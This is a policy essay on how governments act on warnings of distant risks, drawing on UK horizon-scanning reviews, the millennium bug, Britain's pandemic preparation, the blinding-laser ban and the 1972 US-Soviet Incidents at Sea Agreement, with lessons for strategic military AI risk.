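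A ministry can also check each alarm again. In *Oral evidence* to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (2013), Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, said that a ship's lookout needs binoculars to search the whole horizon and a telescope to identify distant objects. Suppose the second check, the telescope, is only as accurate as the first, so it passes 80% of the real alarms and 20% of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the first check's. On average, 3.2 real risks and 3.8 false alarms remain. Almost half of the final list is now real, but the ministry misses nearly two of the five real dangers instead of one. The extra misses are acceptable for minor risks but not for nuclear war.

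In practice, nobody knows how many of the risks are real, and the people who scan for them can estimate their error rates only by following up old warnings for years. Even then, a warning may look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm.

### Why officials ignore sound warnings

The American political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. In the best-known cases, he thought, the leaders who read intelligence reports made more of the crucial mistakes than the people who collected and analysed the information. Evidence of a coming attack is usually ambiguous (troops near a border may be there for an exercise), and busy leaders tend to interpret it to fit what they already believe.

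Betts was also sceptical of the usual remedies. If analysts always report the worst case, leaders learn to discount what they say. If someone's permanent job is to argue against the majority, colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual. This is a serious problem for red teams, whose value depends on people believing that an objection might be right.

Israel's experience in 1973 shows how a false alarm can do damage. It partly mobilised that spring, at considerable cost, and no attack came. In October its leaders hesitated to mobilise again, and Egypt and Syria attacked. The spring mobilisation may have helped to deter an attack, in which case Israeli leaders were wrong to treat the earlier warning as a false alarm.

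Betts drew mostly on famous disasters. When leaders listen to a warning and prevent an attack, there is often no disaster to study, so his cases probably make leaders look worse at responding to warnings than they are.

In *Warning about War* (2019), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat warnings about armed conflict as attempts to persuade, which can fail because of who gives them, what they contain or who receives them. Officials are more likely to listen to people they know and trust, and to warnings that suggest a practical response. They are less likely to listen when they are dealing with another crisis. Meyer and colleagues also caution that hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were, so an official who received 23 warnings and ignored the one that mattered was not necessarily careless.

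A typical horizon scan is unlikely to persuade anyone, because the minister often doesn't know the people who wrote it, the danger is years away, and the report may not suggest any action. Andrew Marshall had direct access to American defense secretaries, but that solved only the first of these problems.

### British reviews of horizon scanning

The British government has examined its own horizon scanning more openly than most governments. In 2012 the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, asked Jon Day, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, to find out how departments used it. The Cabinet Office's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (2012) concluded that Britain had enough resources for the work but often failed to use the results. Staff doing the scanning frequently chose their own topics without knowing who needed the answers. Their reports were long and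 rarely explained what the findings meant for policy, and ministers had little time for problems that might be 50 years away.

Day was blunter before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in December 2013. He said that scanners finished their reports, which were then "thrown over the wall" to policy officials with no arrangement for following them up. He praised the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* as work of the highest quality, but said that most of the rest of government "hadn't the faintest idea it existed." In written evidence to the same inquiry, the government described the report as underpinning the National Security Strategy. Both statements could be true if the few people who drafted the strategy had read the report and hardly anyone else had.

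#### A reform and its critics

Day recommended that the Cabinet Secretary take charge of horizon scanning, with a small group of top officials to discuss the findings and three or four staff to coordinate the work. Chambers (2013) reported in *New structure to help plan for long term* that the government accepted the recommendations in full. The government was partly rebuilding its own earlier capacity, because the Cabinet Office had scrapped its security scanning team only three years earlier (Ross, 2013, *Civil servants have built a telescope*).

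Day told MPs that a senior academic had counted nine or ten attempts to revive this kind of work since the 1950s, and that all had failed. The count comes from one unnamed person, but the review also found that earlier reforms had not lasted.

In May 2014 the committee found "substantial weaknesses" in the new programme. The committee's chair, Andrew Miller, called it "little more than an echo chamber for Government views" because its new bodies were made up entirely of civil servants, according to UK Parliament's *Flawed 'horizon scanning' programme an 'echo chamber' for Government views* (2014). The government replied in July that it welcomed outside challenge (Cabinet Office, *Horizon Scanning*, 2014). Research Professional News reported that by November Miller was complaining that the government had still not brought in a wider range of people or become more open.

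#### Influence is not accuracy

These reviews examined how the government organised and used its scanning, but not how often the scans had been right. Day wanted to judge the new programme by its effect on policy and strategy. That is a reasonable test of whether officials listen to the scans, but inaccurate scans can also influence policy.

HM Government gave the committee a long list of successful studies. A 2004 study of future flooding shaped the plan to protect the Thames Estuary, and a study of high-speed computer trading influenced European financial rules. The second example is useful to the Ministry of Defence, which hoped in 2022 to learn from how the financial sector limits shocks. But the government chose the examples itself, listed no failures, and did not estimate what would have happened without the studies.

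More recent reporting has the same weakness. In a 2025 case study of its horizon scanning, Defra, the British environment ministry, reported that 556 staff had engaged with the materials and that policy teams had used them. The number of readers is useful to know because many earlier reports had hardly any, but it is not evidence that the scan identified the right risks.

A ministry could collect better evidence at little cost by recording, for each risk it flags, a probability, a date by which it should be clear whether the risk has materialised, who received the warning and what they did. NATO's trend reports already estimate when each trend will mature, so outsiders could start by checking those estimates. Once a year, someone should also list the most important surprises and search the old scans for any mention of them. Kott and Perconti recommend continuous checking of this kind for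 military technology, and research into the technologies that forecasters failed to predict.

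## Two dangers governments prepared for: the millennium bug and a pandemic

Governments noticed both the millennium bug and the threat of a pandemic years in advance. Forecasting records mostly show whether people noticed a danger, so these two cases are better evidence of whether governments can then agree, act in time and reduce the harm. Some countries also prepared much more than others, so researchers can compare their outcomes.

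### The millennium bug

Memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers stored each year as two digits, such as 67 for 1967. They expected owners to replace the software long before 2000, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published in February 1999. But many owners kept it, so in 2000 a bank program calculating the age of a 1995 loan would subtract 95 from 00 and get minus 95 years instead of five.

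Engineers knew how to fix this. They found every date in a program and either added the missing digits or told the program to read low numbers as years after 2000. Then they set the clock forward and checked that everything still worked. A common estimate put the cost at one dollar per line of code. Chips built into machinery, such as the controls of a power station, caused more worry because they were harder to find and change.

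*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a US Commerce Department estimate that American government and businesses spent about $100 billion on the millennium bug, or about $360 per person. Other estimates of the total went as high as $225 billion. Some analysts thought Britain had spent about as much per head as the United States, which would come to roughly $21 billion. Most agreed that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per head.

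Very little went wrong in any of these countries. In the United States, some Medicare payments arrived late, a few credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system lost some of its capability. Hong Kong's futures exchange had an outage. The committee knew of hundreds of problems worldwide, but none that caused serious disruption.

#### A joint watch for false missile warnings

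The most serious strategic risk from the millennium bug was a false warning of a nuclear attack. If a date error had stopped a Russian warning computer from detecting missiles, or made it show missiles that didn't exist, officers in Moscow would have had minutes to work out what was happening. Kozaryn (1999) reports in *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* that the US and Russian defence ministers signed an agreement on 13 September 1999 to set up a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado.

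Eighteen Russian officers worked at the jointly staffed missile centre in Colorado from 21 December to 16 January, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators (Los Angeles Times, 2000). They watched data from NORAD, the American and Canadian command that tracks missiles. If the data showed a launch anywhere, they were to discuss it and tell Moscow over a secure telephone line. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*, published before the centre opened, officers in Russia could also use the line to call Colorado if their own warning system failed.

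The Pentagon said it did not expect trouble. The Washington Times (1999) quoted Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre as saying, "We really do not worry about Russia, missiles going off." Opening the centre was still sensible, because a mistake could have started a nuclear war and the precaution needed only a room, some computers and a telephone.

The arrangement's weakness was that Russian officers depended on data from the country whose attack they feared. But Russia still had its own radars, and its officers could compare the two sets of data for days before the new year. To deceive them, the Americans would have had to fake data that matched what the Russian radars showed.

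No false alarm occurred, so nobody can say whether the centre would have stopped one from escalating. But the case does show that rivals can act quickly when they share a deadline. The Russian officers started work 14 weeks after the ministers signed, while the two governments were quarrelling over Russia's war in Chechnya, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* recounts. In June 2000 the two presidents agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, this time without a shared deadline, and it never opened.

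#### Was the money wasted?

Sceptics point to the countries that started late or spent little. If those countries escaped too, the big spenders may have paid for repairs they didn't need. The revised forecasts for embedded chips support this view. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of them to fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 reduced the estimate to 0.001%.

Defenders of the spending reply that the late countries also made repairs, and did so cheaply because others had gone first. The Senate Special Committee found that latecomers used diagnostic software Americans had developed, and that multinational companies fixed their own plants abroad. Many organisations turned their clocks back, which postponed the problem, and others had staff ready to run things by hand. Less computerised countries also had less to repair.

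Governments spread the necessary knowledge quickly once they took the problem seriously. About 120 countries sent delegates to a UN meeting in December 1998, although John Koskinen, who led the American government's preparations, thought probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". More than 170 countries came to the next meeting in June 1999, and by then nearly all had begun a serious national effort. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded, helped them share what they learned.

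The failures may also have been more common than official records suggest. On the centre's website, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found some. The Deseret News reported that Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. Any underreporting probably makes little difference to the argument, because no government could have hidden a national power cut.

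The best way to decide between the two readings is to look at systems that nobody repaired. The chip tests come close to this, and they support the sceptics. For ordinary software, the defenders have the better case. A program that subtracted two-digit years would get the wrong answer in 2000 unless someone fixed it, and even organisations that had prepared heavily missed some errors. Countries that started late are poor evidence of what would have happened without preparation, because most of them did some.

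The software repairs were therefore probably necessary, but much of the fear about chips was mistaken. The $100 billion estimate does not separate spending on software from spending on chips, so the amount wasted is unknown. Some of the money bought new equipment that organisations would have needed within a few years anyway.

The committee concluded that what people knew in 1998 and early 1999 justified the spending. It had spent almost two years urging organisations to prepare, so it was not a neutral judge, but its conclusion is reasonable. The $100 billion was about 1% of what the American economy produced in a year, so a 10% chance of a disruption that cost a tenth of a year's output would have justified it. The clearest mistake was testing the chips so late. If engineers had tested a good sample in 1997, organisations could have spent less on chips and started earlier on software.

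### The pandemic Britain had rehearsed

The British government had for years ranked a flu pandemic among the most serious dangers on its national risk register. In the 2017 edition, the government estimated that such a pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It expected any other new infectious disease to kill up to 100.

In 2016 officials rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. They concluded that Britain could not yet handle the "extreme demands of a severe pandemic" (quoted in The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*). COVID-19 reached Britain a little over three years later. *Module 1* (2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry led by the former judge Heather Hallett, examines why the country was not ready.

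#### The wrong disease

The inquiry found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had planned for the effects of a flu pandemic, such as crowded hospitals, and treated a certain level of illness and death as inevitable. They gave little thought to stopping the spread.

This assumption makes some sense for flu, which often passes from one person to the next within about three days, leaving little time to trace contacts. COVID-19 spread more slowly from person to person at first, so testing and isolation were more likely to work. But BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that Britain abandoned community testing in spring 2020, just as infections were rising quickly. Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, has said she regrets the reliance on a flu plan, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil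 emergency planning*.

Officials can rank the right danger near the top of their list and still prepare badly for it. Governments were right to rank a pandemic highly, but their plans covered only one disease. Officials could have noticed this gap, because some of their exercises in the 2010s simulated coronavirus outbreaks.

#### Lessons nobody applied

Cygnus produced 22 recommendations, and the government planned to fix the gaps by 2018. By June 2020 it had completed eight, BBC News reports. One reason was that in 2018 and 2019, officials who should have been working on pandemic plans were preparing for shortages of food, fuel and medicine in case Britain left the European Union without a deal. The pandemic work was already two years behind schedule before this delay, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*.

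Preparing for a no-deal Brexit was reasonable, since it could have happened on a known date within months. A pandemic had no date, so delaying preparations for one by another month never looked like a serious mistake. Any office that studies distant risks faces the same pressure to postpone its work.

The harm caused by the delay is harder to estimate. Jeremy Hunt, who was health secretary from 2012 to 2018, told the inquiry that Britain might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from other countries. That is a guess, but a somewhat credible one because Hunt was criticising a period when he was in charge. Completing the other 14 recommendations might have helped less than it seems, since they came from a flu exercise.

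The inquiry recommended that governments publish the findings of each pandemic exercise within three months and a plan of action within six. A defence ministry could adopt the same deadlines for its wargames. It would have to keep some findings secret, but it could still tell a parliamentary committee how many recommendations it had carried out.

### Did better-prepared countries lose fewer people?

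The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security produced it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, and the Economist Intelligence Unit. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international norms, and their "risk environment", which includes how well the government works. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, as *Health system resilience and pandemic response* notes. China came 51st with 48.2.

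Both of the top two then suffered badly. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores with reported deaths per million up to July 2020. It found that countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, though the correlation was weak (0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1). Joseph Dieleman, a health economist who worked on another study, told Devex that "we tortured the data looking for a relationship" between preparedness and performance.

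#### Correcting the death counts

The early studies had two large problems. Countries with good laboratories and death records score well on the index, but they also count more of their COVID-19 deaths. They also tend to have older populations, and the disease was far more dangerous to old people. The results also depended on timing. Goldschmidt (2022) found in *The Global Health Security Index* that the correlation between scores and death rates in the larger EU countries and Britain went from 0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021.

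*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma and others, 2024) compares countries' preparedness index scores with deaths in the first 300 days after each country's first case, allowing for national income. A 10% higher score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. After correcting for missing deaths, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after also adjusting for age, with 10% fewer. Only the last result was close to statistical significance.

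Most later studies use excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal years. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, divided each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The average ratio worldwide was 1.79. After allowing for income, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, or about 12% of that average.

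*The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, analysed islands separately because they could close their borders more easily. It used scores from 2019, which the pandemic could not have influenced, and adjusted for income and corruption. Outside the islands, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect 26.7 fewer if its score were ten points higher. On the islands, a higher score made no clear difference.

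| Study | Places compared | Deaths counted | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Countries worldwide | Reported, to July 2020 | Higher scores went with slightly more deaths |
| Goldschmidt | Larger EU countries and Britain | Reported, to July 2021 | More deaths early on, fewer by the end |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 countries | Excess, adjusted for age, 2020–21 | Five more points: death ratio 0.21 lower |
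| Boyd and colleagues | 142 non-islands and 47 islands | Excess, adjusted for age, 2020–21 | Ten more points: about 27% fewer deaths, but no relation on islands |

#### How far to trust the newer results

The result depends on the choice of death estimates. Many countries don't record all deaths, so researchers estimate the missing ones with statistical models. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced their main estimates with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. They argue that those two sources rely too heavily on reported deaths. They may be right, but the finding is not very secure because it depends on one set of estimates, and several members of the team worked for NTI, which helped to create the index.

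The index may also mostly measure whether a country is rich and well run. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all the countries, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the link was no longer statistically significant in most years. Each group was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. But the result fits the American case. The United States had the highest score in the world, yet 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the 2023 study had lower death ratios.

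In the studies by Ledesma, Boyd and Jang, the risk environment was the part of the index most strongly linked to lower deaths. This weakens the case for treating preparedness as a set of plans and laboratories, because the risk environment includes effective government, which takes much longer to build. Early detection also stood out in the work of Jang and colleagues, which strengthens the case for warning systems.

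One component, which measures how well countries rehearse their response plans, is especially relevant to defence ministries. Ledesma and colleagues found no clear link between rehearsals and deaths. A score five points higher was associated with a death ratio 0.11 lower, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.29 lower to 0.06 higher. Rehearsals may still help, but the result is what one would expect if many governments treated their exercises as Britain treated Cygnus.

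The index may still be useful despite its weak link with deaths. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto and others, 2023) questions whether comparing its scores with death rates is a fair test. An index can show that a country has good laboratories, but not whether its leaders will listen to their scientists.

On balance, preparation probably reduced deaths in many countries, though the size of the reduction is still very uncertain. The index is almost no help for Britain, because Boyd and colleagues count it as an island.

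### What carries over to strategic AI risk

The millennium bug was an unusually easy danger to prepare for. Everyone knew the date, and engineers knew how to fix the problem and could test their work by setting a clock forward. No government wanted the bug to cause failures. A ministry that worries about AI and escalation has none of these advantages.

Acting early on AI risks may partly protect others, as it did in the past. If British engineers find a hidden flaw in a model that ten allies use, all ten can fix it. Even rivals benefit from more reliable warning systems, since Russia is safer when American computers don't raise false alarms about missiles. But a ministry that finds a flaw in a rival's targeting software may see an advantage in it and keep quiet.

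The Colorado centre is the most useful precedent. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents, and they could copy the centre by putting officers from both sides in one room for a few weeks when the risk is highest, such as when one country switches to a new AI-based warning system. However, sharing data about AI incidents is harder than sharing data about missile launches. Satellites can detect a launch from the rocket's heat, but if a drone crossed a border, the officers would need to know why, which no sensor can detect.

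The pandemic resembles strategic AI risk more closely than the millennium bug does, because officials could not know when it would come and had to guess what form it would take. But COVID-19 exposed Britain's reliance on a flu plan by chance, whereas an adversary would study the country's plans to find such a weakness. A ministry that prepares for one kind of AI attack may even encourage an adversary to try another.

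There is also much less data on strategic AI risk than on the pandemic. Researchers could compare 183 countries that faced the same virus within two years, and they still disagree about how much preparation helped. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and none of them has been through an AI-driven nuclear crisis. Researchers therefore could not check an index of readiness for strategic AI risk against outcomes across countries, and such an index would probably give higher scores to wealthy, well-governed countries, as the health index did.

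The lesson of Cygnus applies almost unchanged to AI, because it concerns how governments behave rather than viruses. The British government moved staff from work that had no deadline to work that did. The defence ministry set no deadline in 2022 for its wargames and joint studies on strategic AI risks, so its officials face the same temptation to postpone them.

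## Blinding lasers and incidents at sea: one rule made before the harm, one after

A government can prepare for a pandemic by itself, but it needs its rivals' cooperation to ban a weapon or to stop dangerous encounters between armed forces. In 1995, states banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their warships in 1972, after years of collisions. Both agreements have lasted, so comparing them gives some idea of how much timing matters.

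### The ban on blinding lasers

The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's functions. The ban applies to weapons designed to blind the naked eye or eyes with glasses or contact lenses. It also prohibits states from transferring such weapons to anyone.

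Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable optical equipment, even if this sometimes blinds someone by accident, but they must take precautions such as training their soldiers. They may also use lasers to dazzle people temporarily. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, points out that armies may even use lasers designed to kill, and calls this distinction between blinding and killing "morally bizarre".

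In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked on the protocol as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains what the negotiators left out. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The negotiators also ran out of time for an Austrian proposal that states consult each other about compliance. As a result, nobody has the job of checking whether states obey the ban.

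The exception for optical equipment is the largest loophole, because a laser aimed at binoculars, unlike one aimed at a camera, blinds the person using them. Doswald-Beck argues that the exception can't justify blinding someone this way, because the injury would be deliberate. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, reads the text more literally and concludes that it bans only lasers used against the naked eye.

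#### Two decades of warnings

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Arkin. It tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At one, doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

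The experts also expected the weapons to spread quickly because they would be light and cheap. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, quotes the experts' estimate that rich countries would have the lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. The expected spread gave even the strongest armies a reason to want a ban.

Many governments took the danger seriously only in 1995, when the weapons were about to go on sale. That spring, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes. In July, 51 members of Congress urged Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding.

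The United States was the only country to oppose a protocol outright at a preparatory meeting in January. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference in Vienna, Perry announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations. Delegates based the definition of the banned weapon largely on Perry's wording. In October the Pentagon cancelled the Army's laser, little more than a month after the Army awarded the first production contract. The Army had expected the whole programme to cost $250 million.

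A cancelled weapon is much stronger evidence that an agreement had an effect than a new policy paper is. Governments have disclosed nothing comparable since signing the voluntary declarations on military AI.

#### Compliance

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). Crootof wrote in 2015 that no member had ever violated it and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch went further that year, stating that nobody had ever produced them. That claim is hard to verify without inspections, and it may be wrong, since Norinco presumably had such a laser to sell in 1995.

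The weapon had also seen a little use before the ban. Britain put lasers on some of its warships in the early 1980s, and American troops took prototypes to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports the ICRC's account of an American soldier in that war who saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and went blind. The soldier was looking through a rangefinder, so even this case might fall under the loophole for optics.

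Later incidents have been just as hard to classify. In 2018 the Pentagon accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of shining lasers at an American aircraft and slightly injuring two airmen's eyes. China denied the accusation. Even if it was correct, minor injuries do not prove that anyone designed the laser to blind people.

### Did the ban work because it came early?

The best evidence that timing helped comes from the Vienna conference. Governments had called it mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, which were already killing and maiming civilians in many countries. The landmine talks broke down, and the laser protocol was the conference's only success. Armies around the world owned landmines, but hardly any had blinding lasers. Few officers or companies therefore had an interest in defending the lasers, as Collingridge's dilemma would lead us to expect.

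But landmines were also more useful than blinding lasers. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. Some commanders didn't even want lasers used in milder ways. When the Pentagon sent experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni prohibited troops from using them to dazzle people. Armies therefore gave up little by agreeing to the ban.

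Crootof combines two historical studies into a list of twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if:

- the weapon is not very effective, or other weapons can do the same job
- armed forces have not yet adopted it
- states understand its effects
- the ban is narrow and clear
- others can identify violations

Blinding lasers met most of the twelve conditions. In Crootof's view, autonomous weapons clearly meet only one, an active public campaign. Human Rights Watch replies that autonomous weapons could transform war and do far more harm, which makes a ban more urgent. That is a good argument for wanting a ban, but Crootof could still be right that states are unlikely to accept one or keep to it. In a later paper, *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic acknowledge that no single source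 is a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons, although they still think older agreements can supply parts of one.

Only one of Crootof's conditions, whether armed forces have already adopted the weapon, is directly about timing. An older ban shows that prohibiting a weapon early does not always prevent its use. In 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, a weapon no army had yet used. Gas became a major weapon in the First World War anyway, because generals hoped it would break the deadlock in the trenches.

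The laser ban was also early only in a limited sense, since it came 22 years after Sweden's first proposal. Governments acted in the few months between the first advertisements and large-scale production. They could move that fast because the ICRC had finished its studies four years earlier and Sweden had already drafted a text. If nobody wants to hear a ministry's warnings yet, its most useful early work may be preparing a proposal for when people become interested.

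### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy began following American aircraft carriers around the world. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later led the US Navy, called the encounters between the two navies "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken." The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) describes Soviet crews aiming weapons at American ships, firing flares, shining searchlights and steering dangerously close. The Soviets complained in turn about American jets flying low over their ships.

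In May 1967, Soviet destroyers collided with the USS *Walker* on two consecutive days. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that the government consider letting the navy open fire in such cases. The Johnson administration instead proposed talks in April 1968. A month later, a Soviet bomber crashed while making close passes over an American carrier, killing its whole crew. The Soviet government still took until November 1970 to accept the proposal. Naval staffs then wrote the agreement in only two nine-day sessions, according to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

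#### How it works

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) lists the rules of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, use agreed signals, and keep out of the way of ships that are launching or landing aircraft. They must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on another ship's bridge. Pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side must give advance warning of activities at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft. In 1973 the two countries extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover merchant ships.

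The agreement sets no fixed minimum distance between ships. The Soviets wanted one, but American naval intelligence wanted to be able to get close to Soviet ships. Smith notes that the agreement also leaves out encounters between submarines, which were among the most secret operations of the Cold War.

If a captain breaks a rule, the other navy can complain through the naval attaché, the officer who represents a navy at an embassy. The two navies' delegations also meet every year to review the incidents. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the first review, in Washington in 1973. The head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel, told his officers to be completely honest and to accept that the Russians might be right. When an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel instead told the Soviet admiral that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. The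 admiral spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

The reviews continued when relations got worse. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) recounts that in April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of eight violations around a single ship. The head of the navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer replied that the review was the place to complain about violations, and the delegation went to Moscow as planned. According to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018), the two navies still held a review in July 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, have signed agreements of this kind with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between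 NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

#### How far incidents fell

Pedrozo, citing the retired American admiral Eric McVadon, writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Winkler also found in a history of the agreement that incidents became fewer and less severe, according to a review published by Air University.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2018) reports that Winkler's book, which runs to 2016, lists just over 300 reportable American incidents since 1972 with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies combined. That is about seven a year. At 40 a year, the Soviet incidents alone would have passed 300 within eight years, so McVadon and Winkler must have counted different things. SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) still treats a systematic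 assessment of how well such arrangements work as future work.

#### What else could explain the fall

The most obvious alternative explanation is détente. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev were improving relations generally, and the two navies signed the agreement during the leaders' summit in Moscow. The Soviet Union had also caught up in nuclear weapons, so an accidental war had become more dangerous for both sides.

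The Soviet navy may have had its own reasons too. A Soviet captain told one of the American negotiators that the navy had grown so fast that officers in their early thirties were commanding its new missile ships. The navy worried that some lacked the maturity or skill for the job, and wanted rules to control them. It might therefore have restrained its captains even without an agreement. Winkler adds that dealing with the US Navy as an equal gave the Soviet navy prestige at home, where the army usually came first.

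The 1980s provide a partial test, because détente was over by then. In September 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese efforts to recover the wreckage. The US Navy protested under the agreement, and the interference stopped. Earlier that year, Navy Secretary John Lehman had said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped." Lehman was building up the navy to confront the Soviet fleet, so he had little reason to exaggerate its good behaviour. After Soviet complaints, the Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

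The agreement probably helped, because these protests should have achieved little in 1983 if détente had caused the whole improvement. But nobody can say how much of the earlier fall the agreement caused.

#### The Black Sea and China

In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that had entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea off Crimea to assert a right of passage. The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not apply there, because it covers only the high seas. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* discusses the case because sceptics cite it as evidence that the agreement didn't work. The captains on both sides were carrying out their governments' policies, so better seamanship would not have prevented the collisions. The two governments settled the legal question of passage in a joint statement the following year.

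China is a harder case for supporters of such agreements. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on maritime safety. Three years later, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane and the Chinese pilot died. Pedrozo explains that the two countries disagree about whether foreign forces may gather intelligence near China's coast, and that civilian Chinese vessels carried out much of the harassment at sea. Regular talks can reduce incidents caused by carelessness, but they have much less effect when a government wants the other side's ships to leave.

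### An agreement for autonomous systems

Writers on military AI mostly prefer the naval model to the laser ban. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, calls a blanket ban on AI "both unfeasible and unrealistic" and explores confidence-building measures instead. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS (2021), use the 1972 agreement as a model for an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for systems at sea and in the air. It would aim to prevent accidental escalation and make it clearer whether a person intended what a machine did.

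Such an agreement would fill a gap. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* argues that this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft. Extending the existing rules to drones would be a modest first step.

Suppose an uncrewed boat cuts across the path of a rival's destroyer. If the rule is to stay clear, the destroyer's captain can record a violation without knowing whether a person or software was steering. The boat's owner can then check its logs, explain what happened and correct the software. One update could fix every boat in the fleet, which is easier than retraining hundreds of captains. But the rival would want evidence that the owner had fixed the fault and was not just using the software as an excuse.

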